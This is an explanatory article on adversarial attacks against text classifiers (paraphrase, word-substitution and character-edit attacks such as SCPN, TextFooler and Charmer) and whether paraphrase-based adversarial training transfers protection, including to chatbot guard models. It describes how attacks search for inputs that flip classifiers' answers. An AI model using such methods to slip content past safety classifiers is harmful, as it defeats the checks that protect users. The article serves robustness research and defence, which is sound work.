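# Does adversarial training on paraphrases protect text classifiers against other attacks?

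## The attacks, the defence and the question of transfer

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of several fixed categories. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, online platforms use them to flag abuse, and researchers often test them on sentiment analysis, which means sorting reviews into positive and negative. Most current classifiers are neural networks. A developer feeds the network thousands of correctly labelled texts and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Many developers start from a pretrained model such as BERT, which has already processed a large body of general text.

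A classifier can score well on ordinary test sentences and still give different answers to two sentences that mean the same thing. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a film review. A sentiment classifier correctly labelled "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as negative, but its answer flipped when a program reordered the line to "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong even though the right answer hasn't changed, and an attack is a procedure that searches for such inputs.

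With ten rewordings per sentence to choose from, Iyyer and colleagues could change the classifier's answer on 41.8% of held-out review sentences. Some of the new answers were right, because the rewording had changed the correct label. Crowd workers who labelled a sample of the successful rewordings agreed with the original label only 77.1% of the time.

An attack keeps only the paraphrases that make a classifier fail, but paraphrases that nobody selected for this purpose can also change the classifier's answer, sometimes for the better. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, used two small language models to paraphrase 5,000 Yelp reviews. Between 11.5% and 17.7% of the paraphrases received a different sentiment label from the original, depending on the classifier and the paraphraser. Yet accuracy mostly rose, in one pairing from 82.2% to 88.0%, so many of those changes were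 corrections.

### Three ways to alter one sentence

Attacks on text fall into three broad types, each shown below with an altered version of the same review line. Only the paraphrase is a recorded attack. The other two are illustrations and may not change a given model's prediction.

| Version | Sentence | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer | |
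| Paraphrase | in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure | Spelling, and here nearly all the vocabulary |
| Word substitution | there is no enjoyment in watching a child suffer | Word order and spelling |
| Character edit | there is no plesaure in watching a child suffer | Word order and the intended vocabulary |

A **paraphrase attack** rewrites the whole sentence using a system called a generator. Generators differ in what they tend to change. The one behind the example, a syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN), takes a sentence and a target grammatical structure and mostly rearranges the sentence. Back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back, mostly swaps words. In one example from Iyyer and colleagues, it changed "far more pleasurable" to "much more enjoyable" and otherwise kept the sentence's structure. A claim that a model is "robust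 to paraphrase" therefore means little unless it specifies the generator.

A **word-substitution attack** replaces single words with similar ones until the classifier's answer changes. The best-known is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It ranks words by how much the model's score for the correct label changes when each is deleted. Starting with the most important word, it tries up to fifty near-synonyms of the same part of speech and discards any that make the sentence too different from the original on an automatic similarity measure. The attack succeeds if a replacement changes the answer. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the replacement that most lowers the model's confidence and moves on to the next word. On film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while replacing about one word in six.

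Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of the text. The average rating was 3.28, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". When the researchers tightened the attack's similarity thresholds and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

A **character-level attack** leaves every word in place but damages the spelling. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) allowed four edits: swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or replacing one with a letter next to it on the keyboard. They left the first and last letters unchanged because people can read words with scrambled interiors fairly easily. A single well-chosen swap lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from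 90.3% to 64.1%, and a single edit chosen from all four types lowered it to 45.8%. The meaning does seem to survive these edits. In a human check of 50 reviews that had fooled the model, 48 kept their sentiment.

Other authors classify attacks in much the same way. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, sort them into character, word and sentence level, plus a group for mixtures. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla models, separates recipes that edit single words from those that regenerate the sentence. Morris and colleagues note that misspellings sacrifice correct grammar and paraphrases sacrifice letter-by-letter closeness to the original, while synonym attacks try to keep both.

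All three types still work on current systems, though to very different degrees. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a recent model that takes an instruction and a list of options and returns a choice. They measured the attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that an attack turns wrong, then recounted only the successes where two other language models could still recover the right label from the altered text. On 98 sentiment cases, SCPN paraphrases flipped twelve answers, of which one passed this check. With the check, TextFooler's rate fell from 30.6% to 12.2%, and that of Charmer, a character-level attack, fell from 94.9% to 59.2%. The ranking partly reflects effort, since across four datasets Charmer queried the model more than 5,700 times per input on average and SCPN about eleven times. A more persistent search through paraphrases might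 succeed more often, so these results do not show that paraphrases are harmless to modern models.

### Training on the altered inputs

The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on correctly labelled inputs that have been altered to make it fail. In the running example, the developer adds the reordered line to the training set, still marked negative, and retrains the model. Goyal and colleagues found that most work on defending language models uses some form of adversarial training.

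Developers commonly use one of two methods. In plain augmentation, they add altered training examples without checking whether any model misclassifies them. Paraphrase augmentation, the most relevant version here, adds machine-made paraphrases of training examples to the training set with the original labels. In the stricter method, which Pruthi and colleagues also tried, developers add only altered examples that the current model gets wrong, retrain it, search for new failures, and repeat until the gains stop.

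Either way, the developer assumes that the alteration has not changed the correct label. If it has, the classifier is retrained on a mislabelled example. For instance, a paraphraser that drops the "no" from "there is no pleasure" produces a positive sentence that still carries a negative label.

Adversarial training often gives only modest protection, even against the attack used in training. When Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data and attacked the retrained model, accuracy under attack on film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. For single-letter swaps, the same procedure raised accuracy in Pruthi and colleagues' tests from 64.1% to 69.2%. One likely reason is that the possible rewrites of a text multiply with its length, so no training set can hold them all. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word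 Substitutions*. On longer film reviews, their models trained on augmented data reached 35% accuracy under word substitution, compared with 8% for ordinary training, but still misclassified most of the reviews.

### The question as a table

All of these results come from models tested on the attack they were trained on. The question of transfer is whether training on one type of attack also makes a model more robust to another. A grid shows this most clearly, with training attacks as rows and test attacks as columns.

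| Trained on | Paraphrases, generator A | Paraphrases, generator B | Word substitutions | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, generator A | **same attack** | transfer | transfer | transfer |
| Paraphrases, generator B | transfer | **same attack** | transfer | transfer |
| Word substitutions | transfer | transfer | **same attack** | transfer |
| Character edits | transfer | transfer | transfer | **same attack** |

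Each cell shows how much better the adversarially trained model withstands the column's attack than an ordinary model does. The diagonal shows protection against the attack used in training, and every other cell shows transfer. Paraphrases take up two rows and two columns because a second generator may produce sentences quite unlike the first one's. The top row is the one to fill in for a model trained on paraphrases from generator A. A result for the first cell alone doesn't show whether protection transfers to the other three attacks.

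Attackers choose their own methods, as spammers did when they began misspelling words to get past filters, so a defender cannot count on facing the attack used in training. Mathematical guarantees don't solve this problem because they cover only a specified set of changes. Jia and colleagues trained models that provably withstand every combination of word replacements from a listed family, but the proof does not cover reordered sentences or typos.

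### Two opposed expectations

One optimistic expectation is that training on paraphrases should make a classifier harder to fool with any kind of attack. A model that sees the same review in several wordings, always with the same label, can no longer rely on surface cues such as which phrase comes first. The versions share their meaning, so training should push the model to rely on that instead. On this view, every cell in the top row would be filled.

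Some evidence that training on paraphrases protects against other changes comes from a related kind of model, the reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that developers can use the scores to train the chatbot. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with an added penalty for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently, then tested it on a range of other changes, including typos and stray quotation marks. On ordinary chat questions, those other changes lowered the standard model's accuracy in ranking good answers above bad ones by 15.9 percentage points, and the paraphrase-trained model's by 8.3.

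That is probably transfer, but it is less clear that the model learned meaning. On reasoning questions, the loss from other changes also shrank, from 21.9 points to 16.6, while the loss from paraphrases rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5. If the model had learned to recognise the same meaning in different words, it should have improved first on paraphrases. The penalty may just have made the scores more stable in general. The test changes were also fixed in advance, and nobody searched for the ones that would hurt this model most.

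A classifier can learn to handle the constructions that one paraphrase generator produces most often without getting any better at recognising meaning. On the pessimistic view, adversarial training does only this, so it improves robustness to that generator's paraphrases but barely helps against other attacks. With SCPN, for example, Iyyer and colleagues used the same sentence templates to generate the training paraphrases and the test attacks, and they caution that their robustness gain holds only for those templates.

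Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, showed how this could happen in small networks trained to classify sequences of ten numbers. The correct label depended on a pattern, such as two identical neighbours, but in the initial training data the number 2 always appeared with the pattern, so a network could score well by looking for a 2. The researchers then added counterexamples that broke the link. With up to about 2,000 of them on top of 200,000 training sequences, the networks' errors suggested that they had only replaced one rule about the number 2 with another. They began to use the pattern itself only when more counterexamples were added, and for the hardest patterns some never fully did. The result shows a possible mechanism, but not that the same outcome is likely for BERT, because these were toy networks with no pretraining and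 the counterexamples were not paraphrases. Still, it suggests that a gain on the targeted weakness should not be taken as proof that a model has learned what was intended.

Work on image classifiers suggests that some cells could be negative. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that there must be a trade-off between robustness to different kinds of image change in a simple statistical setting, and found similar trade-offs in trained networks. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic distortions of an image transferred poorly to other changes and at times made the model weaker against them. Text classifiers may not follow the same pattern, but these results show that extra robustness training can do harm.

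The two expectations predict different top rows, so experiments can tell them apart, but overlap between attack types complicates the interpretation. Back-translation replaces many words, so training on it already exposes the model to "enjoyment" in place of "pleasure", and the model might resist word substitution for that reason alone. A paraphraser that spells correctly never exposes it to "plesaure". If the model improved against word substitution but not against typos, that would therefore be weak evidence that it had learned to rely on meaning, since familiarity with the changes would produce the same result.

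## Making paraphrases and training on them

Anyone who trains a classifier on paraphrases has to choose a generator, check that the original labels still fit its output, pick a training loss, and decide how many paraphrases to use and how often to replace them. Each choice affects which changes of wording the model is trained on, and some choices that look harmless can lead it to learn the wrong thing.

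### Choosing a generator

SCPN, which reordered the film review about the suffering child, learned from pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different structures. Iyyer and colleagues took the pairs from ParaNMT-50M, a collection of more than 50 million. Its creators took texts that exist in both Czech and English, machine-translated the Czech into English, and paired each translation with the existing English sentence. The two sentences should mean the same thing, but their wording or structure often differs.

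The researchers then ran both sentences of each pair through a parser, a program that represents a sentence's grammatical structure as a tree. Written on one line, the tree for "She drove home." is `(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))`. S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase, and the innermost labels, such as PRP and VBD, stand for parts of speech. During training, SCPN is given the first sentence of a pair and the tree of the second, and must produce the second sentence. Each pair is also used in reverse, so that SCPN does not just learn the translation system's patterns.

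A user who wants a new paraphrase has no tree for it, because the sentence doesn't exist yet. Iyyer and colleagues therefore let users supply a template, which is only the top two levels of a tree. The template for "She drove home." specifies a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop, and nothing about what goes inside them. Given a bare template, though, SCPN tended to lose the meaning and write short, formulaic sentences. So the researchers trained a second network, the parse generator, to expand a template into a full tree that suits the input. The complete procedure has five steps:

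1. The parser produces a tree for the input sentence.
2. The user picks a template, in these experiments from the twenty most common in ParaNMT-50M.
3. The parse generator combines the input's tree with the template and writes a full target tree.
4. SCPN rewrites the sentence to fit the target tree.
5. A filter discards the result if its n-gram overlap with the input (roughly, the share of short word sequences they have in common) is below 0.5, or if an automatic similarity score is below 0.7.

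For the film review, the template was a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, so the paraphrase began with "in watching the child suffer". The parse generator's trees matched the requested template 99.9% of the time, but only 51.6% of SCPN's finished sentences did, although many of the others were off by a single phrase.

Plain back-translation offers no such control. When Iyyer and colleagues translated English sentences into Czech and back, 28.7% of the results had exactly the same template as the input. Not all of the rest were really restructured, because one extra phrase near the top of the parse tree counts as a new template.

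*Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs* (Huang and Chang, 2021) introduces SynPG, a generator that controls the structure of its paraphrases but needs no paraphrase pairs for training. SynPG is given a sentence's unordered words and its syntax tree, and is trained to rebuild the sentence. To get a paraphrase, the user keeps the words and changes the tree. But human raters judged only 76% of SynPG's outputs to be paraphrases and 44% to be grammatical paraphrases, compared with 86% and 64% for back-translation.

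By 2025 and 2026, researchers usually made paraphrases by prompting a large language model. In a typical example, Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, gave an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each of 5,000 training examples with a fixed prompt asking for a rewrite that kept the meaning. The temperature, which sets how random the word choice is, was 0.7, and each output could run to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). This gave about one paraphrase per example. Inoshita then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the originals and paraphrases together for three passes through the data. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used a very simple prompt: "Rephrase the following sentence while preserving its original meaning and tone".

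Language models change more of the vocabulary than good back-translation does. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń, 2025) measured this on short Reddit comments, using ten intermediate languages for each translation system. The middle column below gives the share of the combined vocabulary of the original and its paraphrase that appears in only one of them. The last column gives an automatic similarity score, with a maximum of 1.

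| Method | Vocabulary not shared | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 paraphrase, one per request | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 paraphrase, several per request | 0.82 | 0.68–0.69 |
| Back-translation, DeepL | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Back-translation, MarianMT | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4-turbo | 0.96 | 0.15 |

GPT-4's paraphrases may have kept their meaning despite their lower similarity scores, because such scores tend to fall when the wording changes. Asking for several paraphrases at once made almost no difference. In the last row, the similarity of 0.15 and outputs more than twice as long as the inputs suggest that GPT-4-turbo often returned something other than a translation. A developer who didn't check these outputs would have trained on them.

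On easy tasks, the choice between a language model and back-translation made little difference to ordinary accuracy. On two-way sentiment, Inoshita's classifier scored 0.874 without added data, 0.876 with back-translation and 0.879 with language-model paraphrases. On a task with 28 emotions, many of them rare, the score rose from 0.182 without added data to 0.237 with language-model paraphrases and 0.277 with back-translation. These are all macro F1 scores, an accuracy-like measure that counts every class equally, and none measures robustness.

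Prompting also doesn't give developers a list of the structures the generator is aiming for, as SCPN does with its twenty templates. The prompted model may keep using the same few kinds of rewording. *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this repetition by fine-tuning a language model on paraphrases written by ChatGPT, then training it further to vary its output.

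### Checking that the label still holds

Paraphrase generators can drop or change part of a sentence's meaning. Given the request "give me some water, my lips are dry" followed by a promise to talk, SCPN kept the request but dropped the promise, because the template had no room for it. SynPG, which takes its input as an unordered bag of words, turned "The dog chased the cat on the street" into a sentence in which the cat chases the dog. *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations* (Huang, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) reports the SynPG example and introduces a generator that instead takes a graph of who did what to whom.

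The two filters in the SCPN procedure are poor at catching such errors. The film review without its "no" still contains eight of the original nine words and easily passes an overlap test. The similarity score comes from a model that averages over words and short letter sequences, so it almost ignores word order and would barely change if the dog and the cat traded places. Even after filtering, crowd workers judged that 18.3% of SCPN's outputs and 17.7% of the back-translations were not paraphrases.

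The errors do more damage when they follow a pattern. Suppose the training set contains the review with "no" and the review without it, both marked negative. The easiest way for the classifier to fit both is to give "no" less weight. A few scattered errors like this will probably have little effect, but a generator that regularly drops negations produces thousands of examples that train the classifier to give them less weight. The resulting classifier could even look more robust, since a model that ignores "no" gives the same answer with or without it.

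A lost detail does not always change the label, so the right check on a paraphrase depends on the task. Le, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Adversarial Text Generation based on Seq2Seq models*, worked on voice assistants, where the classifier identifies the kind of request a user is making. They trained a paraphrase detector on labelled requests, counting two requests as paraphrases if they had the same label and, where the data marked them, the same named items. Their generator produced "give this textbook a three" from "rate this textbook a zero". This is a valid training example for the assistant, because both are requests to rate a book, but it would be mislabelled for a sentiment classifier.

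Le and colleagues added a rewrite to the training set only if it fooled the classifier and passed the detector. On one public dataset of requests, the generator's success rate fell from 90.4% to 12.0% when rewrites also had to pass the detector, while on another it fell only from 84.7% to 84.1%. If an attack success rate is reported without such a check, most of the successes, or almost none, may therefore be sentences whose correct label has changed.

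Pinneri and Louizos used a language model as the judge when training guard models, which are classifiers that decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe. The same small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases and then gave a strict yes or no on whether each pair had the same meaning, with an instruction to be wary of negations. They tested the judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted, 64% had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5, and it accepted 57% of all the pairs rated that highly. When they kept only the answers in which the judge was at least 98% confident, 92% of the accepted pairs had a rating that high, but the judge accepted only 6.5% of all such pairs.

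They argue that a strict setting is often worth it, because accepting a false paraphrase gives the model contradictory training data, while rejecting a true one only makes the dataset smaller. In practice, more than 64% of the pairs the judge accepts would probably be good, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were true matches, whereas most of a decent generator's outputs are. If four in five candidates were good and the judge made errors at the same rates, about 96% of the accepted pairs would be good. But a generator's failures may be harder to spot than the test's mismatched pairs, some of which were about different things.

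Strict filtering is also likely to keep the paraphrases closest to the original. Requiring a minimum n-gram overlap does this by design, since it rejects correct paraphrases that use new words. Huang and Chang lowered the minimum from 0.5 to 0.3. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) describes the same trade-off between varied copies and copies that keep their label, and cites an earlier finding that variety mattered more for accuracy in text classification. The balance could be different for robustness, because a mislabelled paraphrase teaches the classifier to ignore a real change in meaning.

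### Three training losses

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce a number called the loss. For a sentence *x*, the standard choice is ℓ(*x*) = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. This loss is 0 when the classifier is certain of the correct label, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. A developer can extend it to *k* paraphrases of *x*, written *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, in three main ways.

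**Extra examples:** [ℓ(*x*) + ℓ(*x*₁) + … + ℓ(*x*ₖ)] / (*k* + 1)

**Consistency penalty:** ℓ(*x*) + λ · [D(*x*, *x*₁) + … + D(*x*, *x*ₖ)] / *k*

**Worst of *k*:** the largest of ℓ(*x*₁), …, ℓ(*x*ₖ)

The first is plain paraphrase augmentation, which Iyyer and colleagues used. Every paraphrase counts as much as any other sentence.

The consistency penalty compares the classifier's outputs on the original and on each paraphrase. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With two classes, if the correct label gets probability *q* on the original and *p* on the paraphrase, D = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* = *q*. The weight λ sets how much agreement matters compared with predicting the correct label. *Improving Zero and Few-Shot Abstractive Summarization with Intermediate Fine-tuning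 and Data Augmentation* (2020) uses this form of penalty for summarization, with back-translated documents as the paraphrases. It treats the output on the original as a fixed target, so training only moves the output on the paraphrase towards it.

Taking the worst of *k* paraphrases comes closest to adversarial training in the strict sense. *MaxUp* (2020) describes the general method of making *k* altered copies of each example, scoring them all with the classifier, and training only on the one with the highest loss.

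A small case shows how the losses differ. Suppose the correct label of the film review is negative, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.80 on the original and 0.90, 0.80 and 0.20 on paraphrases A, B and C. The table shows how hard each loss pushes the score for "negative" up or down on each sentence, with λ = 1. (Formally, the push is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds of the correct label. Before averaging, it is 1 − *p* for the ordinary loss and *q* − *p* for the penalty.)

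| Sentence | Probability of "negative" | Extra examples | Consistency penalty | Worst of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | +0.050 | +0.200 | 0 |
| Paraphrase A | 0.90 | +0.025 | −0.033 | 0 |
| Paraphrase B | 0.80 | +0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrase C | 0.20 | +0.200 | +0.200 | +0.800 |
| Value of the loss | | 0.540 | 0.515 | 1.609 |

The pattern within each column can be compared with the others, but the sizes cannot, because the developer also chooses how large a step to take. With extra examples, every sentence moves towards the correct label, and C contributes 62% of the total push. The consistency penalty lowers the score on A, where the classifier did better than on the original, because it rewards agreement whether or not the answer is right. Training on the worst of three uses only C.

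Suppose that C has lost its "no", so that its correct label is positive. The classifier's 0.20 was a good answer, and all three losses push it in the wrong direction. The consistency penalty uses no label for the paraphrase, but it still trains the classifier to give both sentences the same answer. Taking the worst of three does the most harm, because the whole update comes from the mislabelled paraphrase. This happens more often with a better classifier, because its highest losses tend to fall on mislabelled sentences. If 5% of paraphrases have the wrong label and errors are independent, a set of ten contains at least one about 40% of the time. Label filtering therefore matters most for the loss that takes the worst paraphrase.

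A consistency penalty works on unlabelled text, which is a large practical advantage. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) combined ordinary training on a few labelled texts with a consistency penalty on many unlabelled ones and their back-translations. With 20 labelled film reviews, a large version of BERT misclassified 11.7% of test reviews without the penalty and 4.8% with it.

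Xie and colleagues explain the gain by treating two texts as linked if back-translation can turn one into the other. Adding back-translations of labelled texts as extra training examples spreads each label by one link, while a consistency penalty on unlabelled text can spread it along a whole chain. The argument assumes that linked texts always share a label, so if back-translation drops a single negation, a label could spread to texts it doesn't fit. The argument also implies that the method does nothing for a wording that no chain connects to a labelled text, however much unlabelled text the developer adds.

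A classifier can also become more consistent by giving every sentence the same answer, which minimizes the penalty. Only the ordinary loss on labelled examples prevents this. Pinneri and Louizos had this problem because they trained without labels, pulling the scores of all paraphrases in a set towards a common target. When they used the average score as the target, their guard models drifted towards classifying everything as safe. Answers flipped less often, but accuracy on a separate safety benchmark fell by 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones, compared with before this training.

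They solved this by choosing the target according to the spread of scores. If a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, they set the target at the 25th percentile, near the less safe majority. If a few scored much less safe, they used the 75th percentile, and otherwise the 40th. Accuracy rose by 2.8% for the larger models and 2.4% for the smaller ones. Where the larger models were unsure, however, 28.7% of answers still had at least one paraphrase that flipped the label, compared with 13.8% when the target was the average. The more consistent models were less accurate, so a drop in flipped answers is hard to interpret without also knowing the accuracy.

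Developers can also mix these losses. *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss* (2021) starts from the extra-examples loss but gives harder copies more weight, a compromise between averaging over the copies and using only the worst one. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (Wang and Wu, 2022) trains on the worst altered copy and adds a penalty on the squared distance between the model's outputs. It reports that this simple combination beat methods designed for specific problems. The reward model described earlier, which was more robust to typos after paraphrase training, used a consistency penalty.

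### How many paraphrases, and how often to replace them

Published methods range from one paraphrase per training example to about ten. Inoshita used one. Huang and Chang used four, as did Huang and colleagues, who generated theirs from four common templates. Iyyer and colleagues used ten templates, so each example gained at most ten paraphrases before filtering.

When each example gets four paraphrases, they make up 80% of the training set, so much of what the classifier learns from can contain the generator's errors. If SynPG did as badly on film reviews as in its human evaluation, where 24% of outputs were not paraphrases, roughly a fifth of all the training sentences would differ in meaning from their originals. Many would still have the right sentiment, but the accuracy of Huang and Chang's classifier on unaltered film reviews fell from 91.9% to 88.9%.

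The number of paraphrases alone does not predict this loss of accuracy. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with SynPG, again with four paraphrases per example, accuracy on the same task fell by 0.7 points, from 92.2% to 91.5%. With SCPN's paraphrases, Iyyer and colleagues saw almost no change (83.1% to 83.0%), although their classifier was older and less accurate to begin with. A developer would do better to try different amounts of paraphrasing and measure accuracy on ordinary text each time than to copy a number from a paper.

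Altered examples can also make up a small, fixed share of the training data. *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification* (2019) uses them for about 10% of each batch (the examples used in one training update) to keep the model from overfitting to them. It creates them during training, against the current model, which is the main alternative to making one fixed set at the start.

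A fixed set of paraphrases takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. But if the developer selected them because they fooled the original classifier, the classifier learns to handle them after a few updates, and they no longer show where it is weak. Regenerating the paraphrases as the classifier changes finds its current weaknesses, but doing this with a language model can take far more compute than the training itself. In Inoshita's experiments, training the classifier took about 13 seconds per run, while methods based on language models used more than 80% of a total of roughly 400 GPU-hours.

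A compromise that takes less compute is to generate a large pool of paraphrases once and let the current classifier choose from it. Taking the worst of *k* works this way if the *k* paraphrases stay fixed and only the choice among them changes during training. Sampling helps make the pool varied. Xie and colleagues found that variety mattered, so they had their translation system pick words at random in proportion to their probability instead of searching for the most likely translation. But forcing too much variety can produce bad paraphrases. When Iyyer and colleagues tried a search method that forces a translation system's outputs to differ from one another, crowd workers judged 49% of the results not to be paraphrases.

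Generating new paraphrases before every pass through the data supplies new sentences, but the same generator tends to make the same kinds of changes. If back-translation rarely moves a clause to the front of a sentence, repeating it will add few examples of that change.

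## How to test for transfer, and how such tests mislead

Transfer is an improvement in a classifier's resistance to other attacks after training on paraphrases. Measuring it requires attack success rates for the classifier both with and without that training. Much of the published evidence lacks this comparison or has a related gap.

### What the experiment needs

The table needs a row for an undefended model, which has had only ordinary training and faces the same attacks. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, trained BERT on about 179,000 adversarial examples that TextFooler had made from Yelp reviews. TextFooler then succeeded against 95.1% of test reviews, compared with 90.5% for ordinary BERT, so the training had not helped. Without the figure for ordinary BERT, a reader might assume that the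 training had brought a small improvement. On news articles, the same procedure cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 56.2%.

Some of a defended model's gain over the undefended one could come from longer training. Adding four paraphrases per example makes the training set five times as large, so a model that makes the same number of passes through it gets five times as many updates. A better comparison is a matched control, another copy of the model that gets the same number of updates but only on the original sentences. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot controller on reworded instructions. Its success on a reworded instruction improved by 40 percentage points relative to the original wording, and a matched control accounted for 6 of those points. Many experiments have no such control. Hauser and colleagues' own defence,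 which swaps random words during training, had twelve passes through the data, while ordinary BERT had two.

Each attack then needs its own adversarially trained model, with about the same number of added examples, and every attack has to be run on every model. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* also recommends running each attack at several strengths, because in image models the apparent transfer depended on how much the attacker could change the image. For paraphrases, strength could be the number of rewordings the attacker may try per sentence.

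One training run per model is not enough, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are fixed by a number called the seed. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on the same film reviews with three different seeds. They attacked each copy with PWWS, which replaces words with others from the WordNet dictionary. Accuracy under attack was 16.0%, 27.5% and 17.2%. A useless defence tested once could therefore seem to gain or lose 11 points by chance.

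Finally, the table needs each model's accuracy on unaltered text, because the attack success rate counts only sentences that the model labeled correctly before the attack. Suppose an ordinary model labels 90 of 100 sentences correctly and an attack flips 30 of them, a success rate of 33%. A model trained on paraphrases labels only 80 correctly, and the attack flips 20, a success rate of 25%. The second model looks more robust, but both have 60 correct answers left after the attack. Training may have made the second model mislabel the ten hardest sentences, which were the easiest to flip.

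### The transfer ratio

A gain of ten points against word substitution means one thing if training on word substitutions themselves gains twelve, and another if it gains fifty. The transfer ratio puts the two side by side. For a model trained on attack A and tested on attack B, with each success rate measured for attack B:

**transfer ratio = (control − model trained on A) / (control − model trained on B)**

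A ratio of 1 means training on A protects against B as well as training on B does, and a ratio of 0 means it gives no protection against B. The ratio is negative if training on A makes the model easier to fool with B. It can exceed 1, for example if A produces more varied training examples than B does.

The figures in the next table are invented. The last three columns give attack success rates, so lower is better. Each figure represents an average over several seeds.

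| Model | Accuracy on unaltered text | Paraphrases | Word substitutions | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90% | 42% | 80% | 70% |
| Matched control | 90% | 40% | 76% | 70% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 89% | 20% | 66% | 69% |
| Trained on word substitutions | 88% | 35% | 51% | 60% |
| Trained on character edits | 89% | 39% | 71% | 30% |

Paraphrase training lowers the success rate of word substitution attacks from 76% in the control to 66%, a gain of 10 points. Training on word substitutions gains 25, so the transfer ratio is 10/25, or 0.40. Using the undefended model as the baseline would give 14/29, or 0.48, because it would attribute the effect of longer training to the paraphrases. Against character edits, paraphrase training gains 1 point out of a possible 40, a ratio of 0.025. Transfer can also differ by direction. Against paraphrases, training on word substitutions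 gains 5 points and paraphrase training gains 20, a ratio of 0.25.

The ratio can mislead when its denominator is small. If training on character edits had gained only 2 points against character edits, the same 1-point gain from paraphrases would give a ratio of 0.5, although a different seed could easily erase both gains. A high ratio can also occur when protection is weak. In the TextFooler experiment by Jin and colleagues, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by about 7 points, to 18.7%. A paraphrase-trained model that gained 6 points would have a ratio of about 0.83 and still misclassify more than four-fifths of the reviews under attack. A report on transfer should therefore give the success rates as well as the ratios.

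### Static and adaptive tests

A word-substitution attack can take thousands of queries per text, so Si and colleagues attacked only 488 of the 25,000 test reviews in a standard film-review dataset. To save time, many researchers attack one model, keep the altered texts that fooled it, and reuse them as a static test set for every model they want to compare. An adaptive attack starts again from the original texts and searches for changes that fool the model under test.

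Si and colleagues compared the two methods without any defence. They attacked a BERT classifier with TextFooler, saved the results as a static set, and then retrained the same classifier on the same data with new seeds.

| BERT classifier, film reviews | Accuracy on the static set | Accuracy under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Retrained, new seed | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| Retrained, another new seed | 76.2% | 2.5% |

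Classifiers retrained with a different seed do far better than the original on the static set, but they are no harder to fool with a fresh attack. TextFooler searched for words that fooled the original classifier, and many of those words do not fool another with slightly different weights. Any retrained model benefits from this, including one trained on paraphrases. A researcher who compared such a model with the original on the static set could credit the paraphrases with a gain of more than 70 points that retraining alone would have produced.

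Adversarial training did much worse under fresh attacks too. Si and colleagues report that models trained on TextFooler or PWWS examples performed well on static test sets. But when they ran TextFooler afresh against a BERT model trained this way, the training had raised accuracy only from 1.6% to 3.1% on full film reviews and from 3.0% to 9.0% on single sentences. Training made RoBERTa slightly more vulnerable to PWWS on both datasets. Papers do not always state which kind of test they used, and Si and colleagues had to email some authors to find out.

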